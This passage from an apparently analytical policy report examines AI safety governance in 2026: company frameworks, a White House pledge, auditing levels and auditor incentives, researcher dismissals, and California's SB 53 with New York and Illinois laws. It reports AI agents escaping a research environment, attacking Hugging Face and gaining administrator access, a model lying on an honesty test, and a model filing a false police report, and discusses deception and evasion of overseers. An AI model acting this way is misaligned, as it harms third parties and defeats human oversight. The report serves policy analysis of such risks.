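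OpenAI's policy is stricter on paper than Anthropic's new one, because OpenAI keeps a general duty to delay and must publicly explain any exception, whereas Anthropic has no such duty. In practice, OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met each condition for an exception, and it may not need the exception at all. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts found the text unambiguous, but they had no power to settle the question.

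Anthropic blamed vague thresholds for part of its trouble, but xAI had set an exact one. In August 2025 xAI published a framework in which it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply because this was a coding model. Gallagher objects that a model that acts on its own, as coding models do, is if anything more dangerous when it lies. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

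The limit allowed lying in up to half of answers, which is generous, and xAI still exceeded it within a week. A clear numerical limit lets outsiders see a breach, which most frameworks do not, but it gives them no way to stop the release.

Gallagher describes another way for a company to avoid being legally bound by its promises. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed document to comply with it, and the detailed promises in the RSP stayed voluntary.

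### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

OpenAI has made some promises that it can't withdraw alone. It began as a non-profit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a for-profit company that could eventually sell shares to the public. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, its legal home, and California, where it is based, not to object. Both investigated and negotiated for more than a year. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced concessions under which "safety will be prioritized".

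Under the terms, OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company and appoints its directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or halt its release. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

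The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks these terms, which makes the agreement binding in a way that the RSP never was. Members of the public generally cannot sue, because the law leaves the supervision of charities mostly to the state. But the agreement covers only one company, and it doesn't name a test that a model must pass. It requires instead that directors have the right priorities and that a committee have the power to act. A future attorney general could also lose interest in enforcing it.

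*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review published a year later, criticizes the foundation and the company for having almost the same directors. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to add a director who sat only on the foundation's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. That made two such directors out of eleven. The deadline had some effect, but OpenAI did only what the agreement required.

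In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware served its own subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California sued in November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

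California sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which it could have used against a company that had never signed an agreement. Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court to enforce the 2025 safety conditions. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee can halt a release, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were still experimental.

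## The White House pledge of September 2026 and the hired auditors

On 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the text sets out four "layers of controls and audits". Each company should:

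1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to fix them if they don't;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the auditors' reports.

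Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Nobody announced a penalty for breaking the agreement.

Connor Martin used to negotiate national security agreements with companies for the US Treasury. By law those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and Martin applies the same standard to the pledge in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The pledge's main sentence begins "we believe each company should implement". Martin writes that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies say what they "will" do only once, when they promise to meet regularly to set standards.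 Martin also thinks the pledge leaves their commercial incentives unchanged, since moving staff and chips to safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as a dollar spent on capability.

Others view the pledge more favorably. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, called it a start, and even Martin finds promising ideas in it. A legislature could turn all four points into duties by changing "should" to "shall" and adding a penalty.

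### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the White House's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity are also due by then, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for the controls in place, and they "aim to hold" a first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

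Press accounts differ on whether these dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding" but does not know of any consequence for missing them, while Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the whole accord "nonbinding". "Nonbinding" is more accurate. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that when the task force told the companies in October to report incidents, it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning carries some weight because the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but it doesn't specify a consequence for any particular failure.

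Each company chooses and pays its own auditor and negotiates what the audit covers. The published commitments do not require government approval of the choice, and they do not stop a company from replacing an auditor it dislikes.

### What became of earlier pledges

Seven of the companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made similar promises to the Biden White House in July 2023, and others joined later. Those eight voluntary commitments included letting outside experts test their models and protecting their models' weights from theft. Martin notes that they were more detailed than the 2026 pledge. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored sixteen signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting weights the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company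 that secured its weights well but said nothing about it would also score zero, so the public could not tell how well the weights were protected, and the figure may understate what the companies did.

At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies promised to produce safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. Eight of the twenty signatories missed the deadline by at least ten months, and several companies have weakened their promises to pause, but nobody penalised them.

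Companies have mostly kept the easy and visible parts of these pledges, such as publishing a document, and neglected the parts that are harder or that outsiders can't see. If this pattern holds, all six will probably have hired an auditor by the new year, and some of the audits will be shallow.

The Dumfries House Principles, another set of promises, came out in the same week as the December deadlines. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland two months earlier, and their signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. LaCasse reports that the ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control, but that it is unclear whether they bind anyone. Some appeal to prudence and human dignity, which an auditor would struggle to test.

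### What an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI and dozens of co-authors, is the most detailed plan for such audits. Under the plan, auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft or sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence. They would check the company's conduct against its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

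The plan's central idea is that auditors should examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and badly wrong about the company's overall risk. The public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research model has far wider permissions. An engineer may loosen a filter the week after the audit. A company may guard its public service well but protect the model's weights poorly, so that a thief could steal them and run the model without safeguards. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, and an audit of only OpenAI's released products would have missed them. Auditors therefore need to know what computing hardware a company has, how it uses that hardware and who makes its safety decisions.

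An audit proves less the more the auditor has to take the company's word. Brundage and co-authors define four assurance levels and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
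| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; favourable test results picked from a worse set | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model; continuous monitoring; the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
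| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 only level 1 was available. The plan projected that level 2 would be available by the middle of the year and that levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. It recommended level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Level 4 borrows from arms control and is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

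The White House pledge does not set an audit level. It calls for the auditor to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", which a level 1 audit can't establish because it relies on the company's own account of its practices. In the accidents described earlier, where graders saw models' reasoning during training, a level 2 auditor with samples of the training inputs would have had a good chance of finding Anthropic's 8% error, while a level 1 auditor would have read a policy and found nothing wrong with it. This assessment therefore requires at least a level 2 audit, and an auditor who starts in January could hardly report before the spring. However, a company could still meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by buying a three-week review of one model.

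The fee is a minor obstacle. A $1 million audit would have cost Anthropic about 0.02% of its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. Companies have more to fear from leaked secrets, delayed releases and bad news. Auditors are also scarce. In January, Brundage and co-authors estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff combined for this work. Audits also go out of date quickly, so the plan would have each finding lapse once the company makes a major change to what the auditor examined.

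### When a company picks its own auditor

An auditor who reports a serious problem may lose the client. Suppose the client's future business is worth *V* to the auditor, and a critical report lowers the chance of keeping it by *d*. Let *p* be the chance that someone later exposes a false clean report, and *L* what the auditor would then lose. Honesty pays if

*p* × *L* > *d* × *V*

Five years of level 2 audits at $1 million a year would make *V* $5 million. If a critical report cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%, it costs the auditor $2 million on average. If a false report has a one in ten chance of being exposed, exposure has to cost the auditor more than $20 million for the false report to lose money on average. These chances are invented. A small audit firm may not have $20 million to lose.

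Many auditors are honest even when it doesn't benefit them. But companies can still favour the more lenient ones, who then get more of the work and more influence on what counts as normal. AI evaluators also depend on developers for access to future models, and even a non-profit that takes no fee could lose that access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, as warnings of what happens when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. There are so few frontier AI developers that a firm that audits only them could hardly comply. If its clients were the six signatories and each paid the same, each would provide about 17% of its fees.

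One remedy is to license auditors. An auditor who loses a licence loses every client at once, so licensing makes *L* much larger. Brundage and co-authors want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government backing, modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. It would inspect audits, sometimes by having a second auditor repeat one, and could fine auditors or withdraw their credentials. Lead auditors could not own shares in a company they audit, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before working on matters involving their former employer. Some of these ideas are moving into law. Illinois now requires audits, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act provides for independent verification organisations. Even with licensing, a company could still choose the most lenient licensed auditor.

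If a regulator assigns the auditor and the company cannot dismiss it, the auditor loses nothing by writing a critical report, and *d* falls to zero. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories responded by polluting less.

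AI auditing may be harder to fix this way, because two competent people may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, whereas a second inspector can check a chimney reading by measuring it again. A regulator might also assign an auditor who doesn't understand the systems, or choose one for political reasons. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists other ways to stop companies from paying their auditors directly, including insurers, a levy on the industry and a fund run by a regulator. It recommends none of them yet because the evidence is thin, but it calls for progress on the question by the end of 2026, when the six companies are due to have hired auditors they pay themselves.

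Liability for bad audits would also raise *L*, but only up to what the auditor owns or can insure. It could also lead small firms to refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of a ruinous lawsuit. A developer might even sue an honest auditor if a critical report drove down the developer's share price. The plan therefore includes narrow legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow professional standards. Assignment seems the most promising of these remedies, with licensing to keep incompetent auditors off the regulator's list and liability reserved for gross negligence and fraud.

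### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even a well-chosen auditor needs employees who are willing to talk to it. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later, they published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Korbak and Balesni had led the writing of the 2025 position paper that asked developers to keep models' reasoning readable.

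OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

The researchers give a different account of the firings. Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. According to the letter, Balesni's "cross-company work" concerned OpenAI's promises to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term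 interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reason to control what information its employees share outside it, since a leaked security detail could help a thief, and Korbak could have broken a policy while doing what he thought was his job. An outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI was protecting a trade secret or punishing him for candour without knowing what he told METR.

The dismissals could weaken audits either way. The three fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly, and audits from level 2 upwards rely on staff interviews. Employees who don't know which remarks to an evaluator could get them fired will probably say less. An audit contract could reduce that fear by stating that any employee may discuss anything within the audit's scope with the auditor, who must keep it strictly confidential. For audits at the highest levels, Brundage et al.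 also suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for exposing what a company has hidden.

Under the White House pledge, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, so outsiders would still learn little by default. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes also giving the public a standard summary of each audit's scope, level and conclusions. If a company wrote its own summary, the auditor would attest that it was fair.

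### Legal protection for employees who report risks

California's SB 53 contains the most specific protection. It forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees, or silencing them by contract, for reporting that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. These employees may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel.

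The protection covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices a danger must rely on general law. California protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a superior, but a company can do something dangerous with AI without breaking any law. New York's general labour law also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

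The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect employees and contractors throughout the industry, whatever their role, who report a security vulnerability, a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. They could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, where they could win reinstatement and double back pay. A company could not use an employment contract to make them give up these rights.

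Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill as introduced lists private evaluators among those an employee may safely report to. An OpenAI researcher who took a concern about catastrophic risk to the Attorney General would have a strong claim to protection, but might have none if they took it to METR instead. Legislators who require audits could close this gap by adding accredited auditors to the list.

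## California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

In 2024, before SB 53, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year. For the most serious violations, the state could have fined a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

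Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) quotes his complaint that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and his argument that small models could be just as dangerous. Other critics disliked the fixed thresholds. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, they argued that the bill could eventually cover routine models while missing smaller ones with dangerous abilities.

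A group of experts then studied the question for the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took no position on any bill, but it set out principles that Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used in drafting SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 kept the earlier bill's incident reports and whistleblower protections but dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the yearly audits and the penalties that grew with the size of the training run.

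### What developers must do

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It doesn't cover models trained with less, even if they are capable. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

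The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

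| Duty | Who has it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add their risk assessments | By the time of release | The public |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the urgent cases |
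| Summarise catastrophic risks from the company's own internal use of its models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the act but can't be fined under it.

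Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years, but the act does not empower the Office of Emergency Services to demand that text or to inspect companies.

### The company writes its own rules

SB 53 leaves the content of the safety framework almost entirely to the company. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around its overseers. The act sets no level of acceptable risk and doesn't require any particular test. But the company must follow the rules it writes, and the state can punish it if it doesn't.

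One large advantage of this design is that legislators don't have to know in 2025 which test will be useful in 2027. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, thinks the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so the freedom SB 53 leaves to companies is arguably a strength. If researchers find a better safeguard, a company can add it to its framework and make it enforceable without waiting for the legislature.

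The company has little reason to do so. A developer that promises ten safeguards can be fined for breaking any of them, while a rival that promises two faces much less risk. Anthropic's separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shows how a company can respond to this incentive. According to Gallagher, it defines tiers of risk but does not tie them to any binding safeguards. In Anthropic's view, SB 53 does not cover its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy.

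A prosecutor could dispute that. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", whatever the company calls it, and Anthropic's voluntary policy fits this description rather well. Anthropic could answer that the law requires one framework and it has published one. No court seems to have decided the point. A ruling against Anthropic might just lead companies to shorten their voluntary policies too.

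### Accusations against OpenAI and Google

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation that a company had broken it. The group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without promised safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In its view, the safeguards were required only if a model could work alone for long periods, and it said that indirect tests and its own experts had found no sign that this model could. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped the world rankings for completing tasks alone.

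OpenAI's defence works only if the company is right about both what its framework means and what the model can do. The Attorney General would therefore have needed to win on only one of those points, though the second would be hard to prove without a definitive test. The state's lawyers would not confirm or deny that they were investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

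A second set of accusations, in September, looks much stronger. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53, in which it committed to rating each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found none of these ratings in the reports on the next three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra.

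If OpenAI assigned the ratings privately, it would still have broken the reporting rule, because SB 53 requires a large developer's report on a new model to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. If it did not make the assessments, it would have broken its framework. Its best defence is that it assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. That defence might work for cyberattacks, where OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, "Critical". It is less convincing for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework contains no assessment of that risk. OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance.

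Google's case concerns what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises new evaluations in its framework after a "material increase in performance". Gallagher asked whether it had published any, and Google answered that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the old evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report. Gallagher suspects that the updated mode had already been running on this newer model, which would mean that people used an unannounced frontier model for that week. SB 53 requires a report on any "substantially modified" model, but lets each company describe in its framework how it decides whether a modification is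 substantial.

### California's lawsuit avoids SB 53

California does not appear to have sought any penalties under SB 53. Its suit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face relies on two older laws, although the alleged facts are close to what SB 53 was written for. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", removed safeguards from models during experiments and missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI allegedly admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In one attack, its agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

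The incident-reporting rule would probably have been a weak basis for a case. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, which suggests something far larger than this attack. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could argue that an agent that escapes through a software flaw has not deceived anyone. A developer might therefore have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state that hundreds of its agents had attacked another company for two and a half days.

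The older laws also let the state seek more remedies. SB 53 lets it seek a fine, but Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state also wants a court order to stop OpenAI's risky activities. Under the unfair competition law, the state can collect up to $2,500 per violation. Courts can count violations by the number of people affected, so the maximum penalty for misleading 400 customers would match SB 53's maximum for a single violation. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

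OpenAI's objection that it was singled out has some basis. Four advocacy groups filed a separate suit the same month against five companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, as well as OpenAI. Its examples include an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private groups can't collect SB 53's penalties. They may be able to argue that a breach of SB 53 is also unfair competition and ask a court to order the company to stop, but they would first have to show that they lost money or property because of the breach.

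The state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, and would not describe all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, even an attorney general with subpoena powers had to sue before learning much about what happened, and an emergency office with no power to inspect would probably struggle to get information too.

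### Changing the rules before they bite

A company that expects to break its framework can change the framework first. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The company doesn't need anyone's approval, and the act neither bars it from weakening a safeguard nor sets a standard for the justification. It apparently doesn't have to announce the change in advance either, so on a literal reading it could drop a test on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the change and its justification on 30 March.

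Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. SB 53 would have allowed this even if the policy had been Anthropic's legal framework under the act. The act would have required only that Anthropic publish the new policy and its reasons for the change, and Anthropic did both.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also revising its Preparedness Framework, after Astra came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The revision may not have been an attempt to escape the rules. OpenAI was also adding monitoring with a considerable computing overhead, about 20%, and a framework that failed to prevent the Hugging Face attack probably needed changing. But SB 53 does not distinguish between a company that fixes a bad rule and one that removes an inconvenient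 rule.

The act does put some limits on these rewrites. A rewrite can't excuse a breach that has already happened, so a company has to notice the problem and change the rule before breaking it. The company also has to put its reasons in writing, and a materially misleading reason could itself be an offence. A legislature that wanted stricter limits could require 90 days' notice before a company weakens a safeguard, and let a regulator object in that time. Changes that strengthen a safeguard could still take effect immediately.

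### What a million dollars deters

A company that earns $10 billion a year earns enough to cover the maximum fine in about 53 minutes.

Revenue is not profit, and breaking a rule rarely brings in a whole day's sales, so it is fairer to compare the fine with the gain from a particular breach. Suppose the company has promised to test each model for two weeks before release. Suppose also that a new model adds profit equal to 1% of revenue, or about $274,000 a day. Skipping the test is then worth about $3.8 million. A $1 million fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. If the chance is one in five, the expected fine is $200,000, and the actual fine would have to exceed $19 million before skipping the test became a bad bet. (The 1% and the one in five are invented.)

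The state might be able to fine the company more than once for the same conduct, because the act does not explain how to count violations. Three OpenAI releases with four missing ratings each might count as 3 violations or 12. Twelve violations would bring the maximum fine to $12 million. A judge might be reluctant to allow this, and the act requires a smaller fine for a less severe violation.

The fine works better when obeying costs little. If writing up a missing risk assessment costs $40,000, a company loses on average by skipping it once the chance of the full $1 million fine exceeds 4%. So SB 53 can probably get companies to publish documents on time, and perhaps to make the documents match. It is much less likely to make a company delay a profitable model. SB 1047 would have come closer, because a serious first violation involving a model trained with $1 billion of computing power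 could have brought a fine of up to $100 million.

### New York and Illinois

New York, like California, enacted a weaker law than the one its legislature first passed. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

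The amended act applies from 1 January 2027. Like California's, it makes large developers publish safety frameworks and lets the state's attorney general sue over missing reports and false statements. It is stricter on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and report on them every year. A permanent staff dealing with the same few companies could learn which of their documents to distrust. The higher fine of $3 million for repeat violations matters less, since a company earning $10 billion a year would make that in under three hours.

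Illinois's SB 315 also relies on published safety frameworks, but it adds the outside audits that California dropped along with SB 1047. Before OpenAI released a model, an auditor could have told it that its ratings were missing, months before a watchdog noticed. The auditor could also have objected to OpenAI's reading of the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards while there was still time to add them.

But an audit against a weak framework proves little. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the document is so easy to satisfy. Gallagher prefers the model of American accounting, where an expert non-profit writes the standards under the supervision of a federal regulator, and companies don't write the rules they are audited against. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government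 decides what results it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. This seems the right complement to Illinois's audits, though somebody would still have to write good standards for a technology that nobody understands very well.

More states may pass similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A developer that sells throughout the country may follow the strictest rule on each point, so New York could in practice set the national deadline for incident reports and Illinois the national standard for audits.

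### A law meant to produce evidence

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on how to implement SB 53, argues that the law's purpose is to generate evidence for later policies. On this view, the law should not be judged mainly by what it stops. Governments know too little to write good detailed rules, and the companies hold much of the expertise. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The report calls the law a "critical first step" and argues that more should follow.

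This is a reasonable defence, and the law has produced some useful evidence. OpenAI had published both a framework and reports on its models, so outsiders could see that its ratings were missing. In 2023 a developer could have hidden such an omission by publishing neither.

The public record on incidents is poorer. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law, and the office's first public summary, with the companies' names removed, is not due until 1 January 2027. The figure of more than 80 losses of control became public through a lawsuit brought under other laws. Lawmakers can't learn much from incidents that developers have no duty to report, so the definition of a critical safety incident seems the most urgent thing to fix. It could cover any unauthorised access by a developer's model to an outside computer system, even if no one is hurt.

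Singer and colleagues argue that California must still decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports, and that these decisions will determine how much the state learns. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act's definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The report also calls for a stronger supply of independent evaluators, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. Under the present law, a company whose models had begun to do this internally could describe the risk in a confidential summary and continue the work.

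Few people understand these questions, and they move between the state and the industry. One of the report's authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. Ball, who advised on the report, went to OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the analysis, but the state will rely on a small group of people to check companies that can pay them far more.

### Attempts to override the state laws

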